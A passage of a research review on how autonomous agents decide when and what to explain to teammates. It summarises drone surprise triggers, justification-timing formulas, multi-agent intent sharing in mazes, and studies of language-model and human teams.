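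Gervasio and colleagues concentrate on reconciling, which they think works best before the consequences of a decision appear. If a firefighting drone warns that it is about to divert to a fast-growing fire, its supervisor can still send a different drone. The agent predicts surprises using general norms about what people expect from a cooperative agent, rather than a detailed model of its teammate. Gervasio and colleagues list seven triggers based on these norms. The messages in the table are illustrations for the delivery drone.

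| Trigger | What the teammate expects | How the agent can spot it | Possible message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical deviation | The agent will act as it has before | Compare the action with logs of similar situations | "I normally land here, but the pad is icy today." |
| Unusual situation | Normal operation | Check how rarely these conditions occur | "Another drone has crashed ahead, so I am waiting." |
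| Limits of human knowledge | The agent knows what the human knows | Check whether the decision used information the human lacks | "I can see a fire on the direct route." |
| Preference violation | The agent will respect stated preferences | Check the plan against the preferences | "I am low on fuel, so I will cross the water." |
| Indistinguishable effects | The agent will take the obvious option | Compare the outcomes of the alternatives | "Either way around the water takes equally long." |
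| Plan deviation | The agent will keep to its plan | Look for a significant change of direction or target | "I am turning back to collect an urgent package." |
| Indirect trajectory | The agent will head for its goal | Compare its real destination with its apparent one | "I am going to the depot first to change my battery." |

One event can set off several triggers. When the drone turns away from the fire, it has information the operator lacks, departs from its plan, and no longer appears to be heading for the drop-off. The agent needs to combine these triggers into one message. Gervasio and colleagues were also looking into how to measure surprise, for example by how far an agent's choice falls short of the obvious best one. A patent application by Myers and Gervasio describes a "self-reflection unit" that models the system's own behaviour to find actions a user may not expect.

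The evidence for the triggers is thin. Gervasio and colleagues showed four people snapshots of drones fighting fires and rescuing groups of people, with and without unprompted explanations. All four found the explanations useful, and one singled out those about big changes or counterintuitive decisions. This supports unprompted explanation in general, but it can't show which of the seven triggers should prompt a message.

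Krause and Vossen (2020), in *When to explain*, look for signs that an explanation is needed both from the teammate and in the agent's plans. Their *direct* triggers are questions, commands, and urgency, as when a care home agent notices something a person has overlooked. Their *indirect* triggers are confusion, the agent's own uncertainty, conflicting beliefs, lack of trust, and conflicts of interest, where both sides understand each other but disagree about how to reach the goal. An explanation prompted by urgency is proactive, even though Krause and Vossen class urgency as a direct trigger.

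Confusion can show in a person's face, gaze, posture or voice. For example, "um" tends to mark greater uncertainty than "uh". But these signs appear only after the surprise has happened, so they may be more useful for checking whether an explanation worked, as Krause and Vossen also suggest. The drone can't see its remote operator, so it would have to do without most of these signs. Krause and Vossen did not test their classification in an experiment.

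### Putting a value on the moment

Even with a list of triggers, a system must still decide whether a particular surprise is worth an interruption. *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming* (Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to calculate this for drones that advise a person searching a maze for buried treasure. The drones fly ahead with unreliable treasure detectors and recommend a path, which changes as they learn more. A sudden change can look like a mistake, so the system can add a justification, an explanation meant to convince the person to follow the advice.

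The value of a justification depends on two mismatches:

- D is the difference between the reward the system expects from its recommended path and the reward the person expects from theirs.
- T is the difference between the two paths. The system takes every square that lies on only one of them and adds up γ^distance, where distance is how far the square is from the person and γ is a discount factor. With γ below 1, nearby squares count for more.

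The value V is the largest of three weighted scores, with weights a, b, c and d that the designers set:

V = max(a · D, b · T, c · D + d · T)

The system gives a justification if V is greater than C, which stands for the effort of reading the justification and the risk that people will start to ignore frequent messages.

Suppose both paths offer the same reward, so D = 0, and let b = 1, d = 0.5, γ = 0.5 and C = 0.5. If each path has its own squares at distances 1 and 2, then T = 2 × (0.5 + 0.25) = 1.5, and the system justifies the change. If the paths differ only at distances 5 and 6, T is about 0.09, and the system gives no justification. STEAM's rule also compares a benefit with a cost, but its benefit depends on how likely the team is to know a fact already, whereas the benefit in this rule depends on how far the advice departs from what the person expects.

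To test the timing, Luebbers and colleagues showed videos of three 21-turn games to ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction. The students rated the usefulness of each justification from 1 to 5 when it appeared.

| Timing | Justifications per game | Mean usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Every turn | 21 | 2.34 |
| Every four turns | 5 | 2.74 |
| When value exceeds cost | 5 | 4.16 |

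The comparison between the two versions with five justifications is the most informative, because they differ in timing but not in number. But the students only watched, so their ratings don't show that better timing would have helped them find more treasure.

Luebbers and colleagues then recruited 91 people online to play the game. All justifications followed the same timing rule, so this experiment compared their content. Some players saw what the new path would achieve, such as how many treasures it would yield on average compared with the old one. Others saw how the probabilities of finding treasure on the map had changed, and a control group saw no justification.

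| | Expected results | Map probabilities | No justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures found | 8.89 | 7.38 | 6.32 |
| Moves that followed the advice | 83% | 73% | 71% |
| Trust in the system (1 to 7) | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 |

Players who saw expected results found significantly more treasure than either of the other groups, but trusted the system less than those who saw the probabilities. Luebbers and colleagues warn that showing expected results gives players little opportunity to question the advice. This approach worked well because the drones were competent. With worse drones, the same players would probably have followed bad advice. The probabilities come closer to explaining what changed the drones' recommendation, but players who saw them did not perform significantly better than those who saw no justification.

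### What the agent has to record

Dannenhauer and colleagues argue that agents that choose their own goals need a trace, or record of their decisions, that goes beyond their plans. In another version of their drone story, the drone comes across a serious car accident, abandons its delivery and airlifts the driver to hospital. To explain this, it would need to record:

- the discrepancy it detected, which was an accident it had not expected;
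- the choice of goal, which was to help the driver because its programming puts preventing the loss of life first;
- the new plan, which was to fly to the hospital;
- the reason it did not resume the delivery, which was that carrying the driver had used too much fuel.

These entries support explanations at several levels of detail. If the operator asks why the drone abandoned its goal, the drone might reply that it met a problem it could not resolve, then add details if the operator asks again. An agent that explains itself unasked has to choose the level in advance. For the accident, "I am taking an injured driver to hospital, so I can't complete the delivery" is probably enough for the operator to send another drone.

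Dannenhauer and colleagues leave open whether agents should store their reasons or save space by computing them on request. Recomputing can produce the wrong reason. If the operator asks why the drone didn't cross the water as soon as it saw the fire, and the drone replans using what it has since learned about its fuel, it may conclude that it should have crossed. To recover its actual reason, it must have stored at least what it believed when it decided.

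This is less of a problem for proactive explanations, because the agent can work out the reason while its beliefs are still current. But it still has to remember what it has told its teammate, since each explanation changes what the teammate believes. The trigger for historical deviations also needs logs of the agent's past behavior.

### Agents with several intentions

The drone's goals are to deliver the package, avoid the water and get home. To explain why it flew back over the water, it has to say which goal it put first. Winikoff's coffee-fetching agent can cite its preferences between ways of getting coffee, but it has only one goal. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026), an outline of doctoral research, reports finding no method that answers questions about how an agent reasons with several intentions at once.

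Montese's example is a self-driving car that intends to change lanes and stay safe. It expects to do both until another vehicle cuts in, then puts safety first and stops. The research builds on a 2025 method by Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues that uses observations of an agent's actions to estimate how likely the agent is to fulfil a given desire from its current situation. In this method, "intention" means that probability, not a commitment.

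A low probability is ambiguous. If the car has only a 0.2 chance of completing the lane change, it may have abandoned the change, or traffic may be blocking it. Montese therefore adds a "potential intention", the highest probability the car could reach if it chose every action to fulfil that desire. If the potential intention is 0.9, the car could change lanes but is acting on other priorities. If it is 0.25, conditions on the road are the main obstacle. Montese plans to use this measure to map which intentions help, hinder or don't affect one another. The work is in progress, and so far it is designed to answer questions about an agent's behaviour, not to decide when the agent should volunteer an explanation.

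### When the estimate of the teammate is wrong

Each method for choosing content or timing relies on an estimate of what the teammate believes. In model reconciliation, that estimate is an explicit model, which Chakraborti and colleagues assume the agent already has. The seven surprise triggers rely on the teammate having ordinary expectations. Luebbers and colleagues assume people expect whatever the drones last recommended.

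That last assumption is convenient but often doubtful. Players who received no justifications departed from the drones' advice on about 29% of their moves. A player who has already rejected the old path may not need to hear why the new one is better.

If the agent underestimates what its teammate knows, it tells them things they already know. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* notes that this can be annoying and may reduce trust. If the agent overlooks a teammate's false belief, its explanation can fail without the agent noticing. Suppose the drone's operator has heard an outdated storm warning and believes the detour costs 20 instead of 12. The drone explains the penalty for crossing water, calculates that the operator now compares 18 for crossing with 12 for the detour, and stops there. But the operator is comparing 18 with 20, so the detour still looks like a mistake. The drone also needed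 to mention that the storm had passed.

An agent that is unsure what its teammate believes can look for an explanation that works for every set of beliefs the teammate might hold. In an example from *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, a rescue robot is unsure about four of its commander's beliefs, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible models. The robot finds one explanation that makes its plan optimal in all of them, but part of the explanation tells the commander something she already knows. The same method can produce a single explanation for several teammates with different beliefs, though some of them will hear things meant for others.

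The robot can shorten its explanation by first asking, for example, whether the commander knows that a path has collapsed. If she does, it may have nothing left to explain. However, answering the question can take more of her attention than reading a redundant sentence.

None of this helps with a belief that the agent never considered. If the storm warning is not among the possibilities the drone considered, an explanation that works for all of them can still fail. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* suggests that the agent treat an unsatisfactory response as a sign that its estimate is wrong and ask for more information. This works only if the operator objects, because the drone can't tell whether a silent operator is satisfied or has given up on it.

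*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes an approach that relies less on guessing. The user asks why the plan does not do something else, and the planner adds the suggestion to the problem as a constraint. An operator could ask why the drone didn't fly over the water and see what a plan with that route would involve. But the operator has to notice the problem and ask, so this approach cannot replace a warning before the drone turns.

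Software teammates could avoid much of the guesswork. Two programs that use the same format can send each other their models and compute the differences exactly, while a person can't hand over a complete list of beliefs.

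## Experiments with teams of software agents

In practice, most teams of software agents can't simply send each other everything they know. The channel may be narrow, the agents may store what they know in a form that others cannot read, or the recipient may be unable to use everything it gets. Their designers therefore still have to choose what to send. Suppose two software players in BW4T need an orange block. Either of them could send the other four kinds of content:

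| Content | Example | What the partner can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | "There is an orange block in A1." | Stop searching for one |
| Goal | "I will deliver the orange block." | Start looking for the next colour |
| Plan | "I will go to A1, then deliver the block." | Keep out of the doorway of A1 |
| Reason | "I am going to A1 because its orange block is the closest." | Predict where the sender will go if that block is gone |

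The observation is only a status report. The goal and the plan explain why the player walks to A1, and the reason also explains why the player chose that block over another.

Agents that learn by trial and error often send messages as vectors, lists of numbers whose meaning nobody decides in advance, which makes it harder to say what counts as an explanation. A vector can still serve as one if it reflects whatever produces the sender's action and the recipient acts on it. Experimenters can check whether the recipient uses a message by altering it and seeing what changes. To find out whether the message reflects the sender's decision, they have to examine how the sender works.

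### Why shared observations are not enough

Agents can know everything about their situation and still get in each other's way. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (Vyaltsev, Andreychuk et al., 2026) demonstrates this with two agents that have to swap ends in a corridor one cell wide, with a single side cell where one can step aside. At one point in the swap, either agent can go while the other waits, but they collide if both go and make no progress if both wait.

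Suppose the two agents learn from an expert planner that lets each of them go first half the time. Each agent correctly learns to go with probability 1/2. But if they then choose independently, each of the four combinations of going and waiting has probability 1/4, so half the time they either both go and collide or both wait and stall.

Vyaltsev and colleagues turn this into a general formula. Even the best team of agents that choose separately will differ from the expert's joint behaviour by at least:

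gap = TC(A | X) + Σ I(A_u ; X_−u | X_u)

A stands for the agents' actions and X for everything they collectively know when they act. X_u is what agent u knows, and X_−u is what the others know. The sum measures how much each agent would learn about its own correct action from the others' information. TC(A | X), the total correlation, measures how much the agents' actions still depend on one another once X is fixed.

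Sharing observations can reduce the sum to zero, but it can't change the total correlation. In the corridor, the total correlation is log 2, or one bit, which is just enough to determine who goes first. To remove it, the agents have to share information about their own choices.

The formula measures how well a team imitates an expert that uses both solutions. It does not prove that every team needs messages. Agents with a fixed rule, such as letting the one on the left go first, could swap ends without communicating.

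### Exchanging choices before acting

The system that Vyaltsev and colleagues built, called DMM, has agents exchange provisional choices at every step of their journey:

1. Each agent starts with a random "intent", which consists of a score for each of its five actions (waiting or moving in one of four directions).
2. It sends its intent to nearby agents, along with a learned vector that has no assigned meaning.
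3. It reads its neighbours' messages and votes for one action.
4. It moves its intent a quarter of the way towards that vote, then goes back to step 2.
5. After four rounds, it takes the action with the highest score.

The agent uses the intent to make its decision, rather than composing it afterwards as an explanation. However, neighbours receive only the version from before the last vote, so an agent can still act differently from what it last announced.

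For the corridor test, Vyaltsev and colleagues trained five copies each of DMM and three other systems whose agents communicate but choose their final actions separately. They then sampled 1,000 joint actions from each copy at the point where either agent could go first.

| System | One goes, one waits | Both wait | Both go |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMM | 94.8% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| LC-MAPF | 49.9% | 22.7% | 27.4% |
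| MAGAT+ | 49.5% | 23.5% | 26.9% |
| HMAGAT | 50.3% | 22.5% | 27.1% |
| DMM, expert's help phased out | 50.1% | 23.3% | 26.6% |

The 95% interval for DMM's success rate extends 1.1 percentage points either side of the estimate. The same agents succeeded 83.7% of the time with two rounds of exchange and 99.9% of the time with twelve. A single announcement is therefore not enough, because the agents also need a chance to adjust to the information they receive.

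The last row of the table shows that message format alone does not ensure coordination. During training, Vyaltsev and colleagues often replaced an agent's vote with the expert's action so that the intents agents exchanged carried useful information. In the standard version, they kept the replacement rate at or above 80%. When they phased the replacements out completely, the agents still exchanged intents in the same format but coordinated no better than chance. This is probably because agents learn to use a teammate's intents only if those intents are informative during training.

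### Removing, freezing and shuffling the intent

Vyaltsev and colleagues also altered the messages between fully trained agents navigating mazes in teams of up to 80. They changed only what each agent's neighbours received and left the agent's own decision process alone. For each team size, they ran the same 128 tasks with every version and counted a task as a success if all the agents reached their goals.

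| What neighbours receive | What the change isolates | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The intent without the learned vector | How much agents rely on the unlabelled part of the message | Limited drop |
| The learned vector without the intent | How much they rely on the intent | Sharp drop as teams grow |
| The learned vector and the sender's first intent, repeated every round | Whether they need updates or just a message in the usual format | About as bad as removing the intent |
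| Complete messages, shuffled between agents | Whether it matters which agent a message belongs to | Sharp drop as teams grow |

Vyaltsev and colleagues plot these success rates as curves without listing the values, so the ranking of the versions is clearer than the size of the differences between them.

The frozen intent is the most informative of the four. An agent's first intent is random, so repeating it gives neighbours a message that looks normal but carries almost no information about what the sender will do. The agents then did about as badly as with no intent at all, so they must have been using the updates. The shuffled version mixes up whole messages, including the learned vector, so it can't show what would happen if only the intents reached the wrong agents.

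Each DMM agent already observes the goals of nearby agents, so the new information in an intent is the agent's next move. In a crowded maze, knowing a teammate's destination evidently isn't enough to decide who should enter a passage first.

All four changes measure what trained agents have come to depend on, but a team trained without intents might have found another way to coordinate. LC-MAPF is close to such a team, since it has the same network design and training data as one version of DMM and about the same number of parameters. That version generally succeeded more often than LC-MAPF, although the two were similar in some settings. After further training by trial and error, DMM completed all 128 warehouse tasks with 192 agents, while LC-MAPF completed 120. On city maps with 256 agents, DMM completed 118 and LC-MAPF 103. But LC-MAPF did not get the extra training, so these margins can't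 be attributed to the intents alone.

### Sending an imagined plan

DMM agents announce only their next move, but the agents in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025) describe several moves at once. Two agents and two goals are placed on a square grid, and the agents succeed if they occupy different goals within 200 steps. Each agent sees only two cells in any direction, so it often doesn't know where the goals or its teammate are.

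Hill and colleagues compared three designs. In one, the agents could not communicate. In another, each agent sent a single bit at every step and had to learn what to use it for. In the third, each agent simulated its next three moves with a learned model of the world, then compressed the result into eight symbols.

| Grid | No communication | One learned bit | Imagined plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.0% | 30.8% | 99.9% |
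| 15 × 15 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 96.5% |

Several things besides the plan could have contributed to this very large gap. Each of the eight symbols has eight possible values, so a plan message can carry 24 bits, compared with one in the simpler design. Hill and colleagues also tried giving the simpler agents larger messages, including four symbols with 100 values each, or about 27 bits. Those agents failed to reach even a 1% success rate, so a larger message was not enough by itself. But the planning agents also had additional networks for imagining and summarising, and no version had those networks without the plan.

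Despite the title, none of the designs had agents simply report what they saw. The imagined plan also starts from an encoding of the agent's observations, so the eight symbols may well reveal a goal's location to the teammate. The experiment therefore can't separate the value of knowing a partner's plan from the value of knowing what the partner has seen.

The score of zero for agents without communication also looks odd. In an easier 6 × 6 grid where agents could see three cells, Hill and colleagues took trained one-bit agents and replaced every message with a constant, which carries no information. The success rate only fell from 31.9% to 30.3%. The larger grids are harder, but a score of exactly zero suggests that training failed, not that the task is impossible without messages. Hill and colleagues don't report repeated training runs or intervals, and they describe the constant-message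 test only for the one-bit agents.

The plan messages are also not guaranteed to be accurate. An agent draws its real move and the first move of its imagined plan separately from the same probabilities, so the two can differ. Training rewards messages that help the team reach the goals, and nothing checks whether the agent follows the plan it sent. A person watching the exchange would see eight symbols with no explanation of what they mean.

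### Watching a partner, pooling knowledge or guessing

Agents that run on language models might not need to be told a partner's intentions if they could work them out. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, tested this in simulated homes, where two agents do chores such as moving plates from the dining table to the kitchen. One agent plays a robot and the other a person, but the same language model controls both. They can't send each other goals, plans or reasons. Szlatincsán and colleagues switched three other things on and off independently:

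- **Partner's state:** while the agents are in the same room, each sees what the other is doing, for example walking or picking up an apple.
- **Object knowledge:** when the agents are in the same room, they pool what they know about the objects in the house, instantly and without errors.
- **Prediction:** before choosing its own action, each agent has to predict its partner's next one.

Seeing the partner's state is like getting a status report, and pooling knowledge about objects amounts to sharing observations. With prediction, the agent has to work out the partner's intention itself.

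Szlatincsán and colleagues ran all eight combinations with four language models on 1,000 tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agents completed, first without prediction and then with it.

| Available information | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.9 → 55.0 | 76.0 → 72.9 | 80.4 → 76.0 | 82.3 → 75.2 |
| Object knowledge | 54.3 → 56.2 | 76.9 → 72.1 | 79.9 → 75.8 | 82.2 → 75.6 |
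| Partner's state | 58.8 → 56.6 | 76.2 → 72.5 | 81.2 → 79.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 |
| Both | 62.3 → 57.2 | 77.5 → 72.8 | 81.1 → 78.6 | 82.4 → 80.0 |

Each figure comes from a single run. The standard errors imply 95% intervals of roughly two to three points on either side, so many of the differences between rows could be due to chance.

For the three stronger models, neither kind of information clearly changed how many tasks the agents completed, but both affected how much work they wasted. Pooling object knowledge shortened Gemini's episodes by 25% and DeepSeek's by 23%, presumably because the agents no longer searched for things their partner had already found. Seeing the partner's state cut unnecessary rearrangements from 44.3% to 33.0% of all actions for Gemini and from 38.2% to 28.1% for DeepSeek. Agents that could see their partner's state also received whatever the partner could see at that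 moment, which may account for some of this reduction.

Some of the time saved came at the end of the task. The simulated person could clean, fill and switch things on, while the robot could only move objects and open or close things. An object usually has to be in place before someone can clean it or switch it on, so the person's work often had to wait for the robot's. The robot tended to finish first and leave its partner working alone. The two kinds of information together shortened that period for every model.

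Pooled object knowledge alone made the weakest model, Llama 8B, perform worse. It completed 54.3% of the tasks instead of 60.9%, and its unnecessary rearrangements rose from 62.3% to 69.6%. It did best when it also saw what its partner was doing. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that the pooled facts caused trouble because they were not labelled with who contributed them, so an agent may find that a cup has moved without being able to tell that its partner moved it. They recommend labelling shared facts with their source but did not test this. The maze experiment is consistent with their explanation, since agents there also did badly when shuffled messages kept them from connecting information with the teammate it belonged to.

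In a further test, Szlatincsán and colleagues gave the two Llama models complete knowledge of every object at all times. Episodes became 43% shorter, but 94% of the smaller model's wasted effort and 86% of the larger model's remained. As in the corridor, the agents still duplicated each other's work despite having perfect information about the world.

### When agents guess their partner's next move

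Asking the agents to predict each other lowered the success rate in 15 of the 16 comparisons in the table, by between 2.1 and 7.1 points. If prediction made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the probability of a result this lopsided would be about 1 in 2,000. The comparisons are not fully independent, because the same models attempted the same tasks in each, but the pattern is too consistent to dismiss.

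The agents thought about each other more when told to predict what their partner would do. They mentioned their partner in 55% to 100% of their planning steps, compared with 10% to 53% without prediction. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that agents acted on wrong predictions and left chores undone because they believed their partner was handling them. The instruction to predict also made the prompt longer and added a list of the partner's possible actions, and these changes may have caused part of the loss in performance.

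The predictions were poor even by a generous standard. Szlatincsán and colleagues first counted a prediction as correct if it matched either the partner's current action or its next one. When they counted only the next action, accuracy at predicting the type of action fell by more than a third on average. Even with complete information about the house, the best model predicted the type correctly less than 46% of the time.

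Language models of this kind evidently can't reliably infer a partner's intentions, which is a reason to have agents state their own. But no version of the experiment let an agent tell its partner what it would do next, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Taking away messages, notes or reasoning

In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) let language models talk to each other. Their benchmark, ALEM, is a survival game in which three agents gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. Some tasks need only one agent, while others need several to act on the same target in the same turn, or one to start a job and another to finish it within a few turns. On each turn, an agent can broadcast a message of up to 400 characters and write itself a private note of up to 1,000.

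ALEM scores the two types of task separately, each as a percentage of the highest possible reward. Tessera and colleagues tested 13 models in teams of identical copies, then removed one component at a time from two of the strongest. They used the hardest setting and ran 10 games with the full version of Gemini 3.1 Pro and 20 with the full version of Gemma 4 31B. The brackets show 95% intervals.

| | Gemini, joint tasks | Gemini, other tasks | Gemma, joint tasks | Gemma, other tasks |
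|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 17.5 [13.5, 21.5] | 13.8 [11.2, 16.6] | 8.8 [6.9, 10.9] | 7.3 [5.9, 8.9] |
| No messages | 5.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| No private notes | 13.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Less reasoning | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

Without messages, Gemini lost 70% of its score on joint tasks but only 16% on the others. Gemma lost 57% on joint tasks, and its slight gain on the others was within the margin of error. Messages therefore helped mainly where agents were highly interdependent. One advantage of this comparison over the maze experiment is that the language models had no training in ALEM, so they had not learned to depend on a channel that the experimenters then removed.

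The other rows are harder to interpret. Removing private notes lowered Gemini's score on joint tasks by 4.4 points, not much more than the uncertainty in the full version's score alone, and made almost no difference to Gemma. Reducing reasoning lowered both models' scores on both types of task. Tessera and colleagues could switch Gemma's reasoning off but could only turn Gemini's down to its lowest setting. With less reasoning, Gemini's messages also shrank from 132 to 53 characters on average and mentioned future steps much less often. Worse messages may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of reasoning.

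Agents also need more than the ability to communicate. In another test, Gemma received the rules of the game but no information about how joint tasks work or which targets need more than one agent. It could still send messages, but it scored only 0.7 on joint tasks, compared with 8.8 when it had that information. Agents that are good at the game can also coordinate poorly. GPT-5.4 scored 11.8 on ordinary tasks, second only to Gemini, but only 4.2 on joint ones.

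ALEM imposes no penalty for sending a message beyond the effort of writing it. It can show that a team does better with messages than without them, but not whether each message was worth sending, which STEAM's rule was designed to determine.

### What the agents told each other

Tessera and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, classify the content of a sample of the messages from all three difficulty levels.

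| Content | Gemini's messages | Gemma's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes or refers to a joint target | 39.1% | 30.6% |
| Asks a particular teammate to do something | 41.1% | 31.1% |
| Coordinates timing | 35.7% | 21.7% |

When the hardest setting is considered by itself, only the difference in timing is large enough to rule out chance. The classifier was fairly consistent when it labelled the same messages twice, but Tessera and colleagues did not compare its labels with those of human readers.

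Almost all of this communication was unprompted. Fewer than 2% of either model's messages in the hardest setting contained a question, so agents that explained themselves only when asked would hardly ever have done so. Only 5% to 6% of the messages contained an acknowledgement such as "okay" or "got it". The agents mostly announced what they were doing, asked for help and assigned tasks.

The agents often didn't tell teammates their plans. When Gemma's private reasoning contained a plan of several steps, it wrote a plan in its notes or a message only 60.3% of the time, compared with 88.8% for Gemini. These figures overstate how often teammates learned of a plan, because they include plans written only in private notes. They also don't show whether teammates needed the plans that the agents left out.

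A clear, confident message can also be wrong. In one example from Tessera and colleagues, an agent proposes that all three agents cut down a tree together. It says it will take the west side and assigns "Agent 0" to the north and "Agent 2" to the south. But the transcript labels the sender as agent 0, which would leave agent 1 without a place. Either the sender mixed up the numbers or the transcript has the wrong label. Tessera and colleagues did not measure how often messages were inaccurate.

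Some messages do contain reasons. One Gemini agent reports that it failed to make a pickaxe because of a penalty attached to its role, and says it will try again before joining the others. A Gemma agent asks a teammate to give it priority for food because its health is critical. These are proactive explanations. Teammates could learn from the first why the agent is late, and could use the second to weigh the request against their own needs.

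None of the nine message categories that Tessera and colleagues used covers reasons, so nobody knows how often agents gave them. Removing all messages doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, because it also removes goals, plans and requests. To measure that effect, an experimenter would have to let agents send the same announcements with and without reasons. A third version with false reasons would show whether the reasons have to be true or whether a longer message is enough to change what teammates do.

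### Teams of different models

In all the tests above, the teammates were copies of the same model or had trained together. An agent may more easily interpret a message that it could have written itself. Tessera and colleagues therefore also tested six teams of different models and compared each team's score with the average score its members got when playing with copies of themselves.

All six mixed teams did worse on joint tasks, by 3.3 points on average, although five of them did better on the other tasks. Joint-task scores also depended on which model played which role. A team of Gemini and two Gemma models scored 5.0 with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6 with Gemini as the miner. Both scores were below the 11.9 that its members averaged in single-model teams.

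Tessera and colleagues suggest that mixed teams may have to reconcile different communication habits or plan over different lengths of time. They treat these results as preliminary, since they tested only six teams, most in 10 games each. A weaker member could also hold back a joint task whatever anyone tells it, because some of these tasks need all three agents to act in the same turn.

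## Experiments in which people work alongside an explaining agent

Before the ALEM experiments, Harbers and colleagues had people work in BW4T and compared the same announcements with and without reasons, which the ALEM experiments did not do. Later studies used other tasks and other kinds of explanation, including diagrams and speech. Most of them measure how well the person and the agent perform together and how the person feels about the agent, and the two measures often don't match.

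### The same messages with and without goals

Harbers and colleagues had sixteen people each play two games with a software partner, delivering six blocks per game. In both games, the partner reported what it saw, such as "Room B2 is empty", and what it did, such as "I picked up a red block". In one game it also gave the goals behind its actions, as in "I am going to Room C2 to deliver a light green block". This made its messages longer but not more frequent. The researchers varied which game came first because people might play better the second time.

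The teams took 596 seconds on average with goals and 593 without. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 95% of the time (p = 0.95). The ratings favoured the version with goals:

| Statement, rated from 1 to 7 | With goals | Without goals |
|---|---|---|
| I had a good idea of what the agent was doing | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| I understood the reasons behind the agent's behaviour | 5.9 | 5.7 |
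| The agent performed the task effectively | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| We performed the task effectively as a team | 5.7 | 5.1 |

Only the first difference is statistically significant (p = 0.030), and it is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests because participants rated seven statements. With seven independent comparisons, there is about a 30% chance that at least one passes the usual threshold of p < 0.05 by luck. The participants' views on the amount of information are more convincing. Ten of the 16 said that the partner that did not give goals told them too little, while only one said this of the partner that did. Nobody said that either version told them too much.

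The result for speed is also less certain than the nearly equal averages suggest, because times varied a lot from game to game. The reported averages and p-values imply a 95% interval of roughly 85 seconds on either side of the difference, so the goals could have shortened or lengthened a ten-minute game by a full minute without the experiment detecting it. Harbers and colleagues nevertheless think a larger sample would probably not have revealed a difference, because the average times were so similar.

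Harbers and colleagues also compared the ratings with actual performance and found several negative correlations. In the version with goals, for example, the correlation for the team's effectiveness was −0.55. They took this to mean that people were poor judges of their teams. However, they measured performance by completion time, where lower is better. Unless they reversed the scale, a negative correlation means that people in faster teams gave higher ratings, as accurate judges would.

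### Why the goals may have added little

Harbers and colleagues suggest five reasons why the goals did not speed up the teams. The most persuasive is that people could usually work out the partner's motives from what it did. The partner reported the contents of the rooms it searched, and both players could see which colours the team still needed. If it had reported a light green block in C2 and light green was next, people could tell from "I'm going to Room C2" why it was going there. This would also explain why people rated their understanding of its reasons 5.7 out of 7 even when it didn't state any.

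People may also have expected the partner to cooperate. Harbers and colleagues had warned them that it might search in the wrong places or ignore their messages, but several assumed it was cooperative unless they saw otherwise. They were right, so its stated goals only confirmed what they already believed. Harbers and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with a less capable partner, such as a colour-blind one, whose stated goals could reveal that it had mistaken one block for another.

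The explanations may also have given too little detail. The partner stated its immediate goal but never its strategy, such as the order in which it would search the rooms.

The remaining two reasons are compatible with a real benefit that did not show up in the completion times. People may have coordinated better, but reading longer messages may have used up the time this saved, especially when they had to enter a room, pick up a block and report it in quick succession. The times were also very noisy, because some players confused yellow with light green, some changed strategy between games, and some were lucky in where they searched first.

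Harbers and colleagues reported only the total time. Experimenters can test whether reading time cancelled out better coordination by measuring the two separately. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend counting conflicts between teammates as well as timing the task. If the goals had reduced duplicated searches but not total time, reading time would be a plausible explanation.

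### Experts, novices and decision trees

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021) used a more complicated task in the building game Minecraft. A person and a software partner had to build a house from 89 pieces. The partner gathered materials, made tools and left its surplus in a shared chest, but only the person could build. The partner chose its next action using a decision tree, a short series of questions about the state of the game with an action at the end of each branch.

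Thirty people each built the house with the partner three times, with a different display each time:

- no explanation;
- a short phrase naming the partner's current action, such as "Chop Birch Wood";
- the whole decision tree, with the branch the partner was following highlighted.

The phrase that Paleja and colleagues call a "status explanation" is a status report, because it leaves out why the partner needs birch wood. Only the tree includes reasons. In all three versions, people could also watch the game from the partner's point of view.

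The participants had first built the house alone, and their times fell into two clusters. Paleja and colleagues called the 17 faster builders experts and the other 13 novices, although everyone had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Novices finished significantly faster with the phrase than with the tree or no explanation, and the tree did not help them. Experts took significantly longer with explanations than without.

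Half of the participants also saw the partner's guesses about what they were doing, such as "Human is Building". Experts who saw these guesses were significantly slower than experts who saw only how the partner chose its own actions. Seeing the guesses made no significant difference to novices.

In a separate experiment on how much people learned from the displays, 48 people watched recorded games and answered factual questions every two minutes. Both displays improved their understanding of how the partner made decisions, and Paleja and colleagues report in their supplement that the tree improved it more than the phrase did. Only the tree significantly improved people's predictions of what the partner would do next. Since the tree measurably improved viewers' understanding but did not help the builders finish sooner, the gap between understanding and performance is not only due to people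 overrating what they know.

The builders rated the partner as more intelligent, closer to them, and a better teammate with the tree than with no explanation. Novices and experts gave similar ratings, so the experts apparently liked the explanation even though it slowed them down.

Paleja and colleagues think experts lost time because they paid attention to the display and learned too little from it to make up for the lost time. This is plausible, but workload ratings did not differ between the displays, so either the effort was too small for people to notice or something else slowed them down. The split between experts and novices also needs to be tested again, because Paleja and colleagues made it after seeing the building times and one group had only 13 people.

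### Three levels of agent transparency

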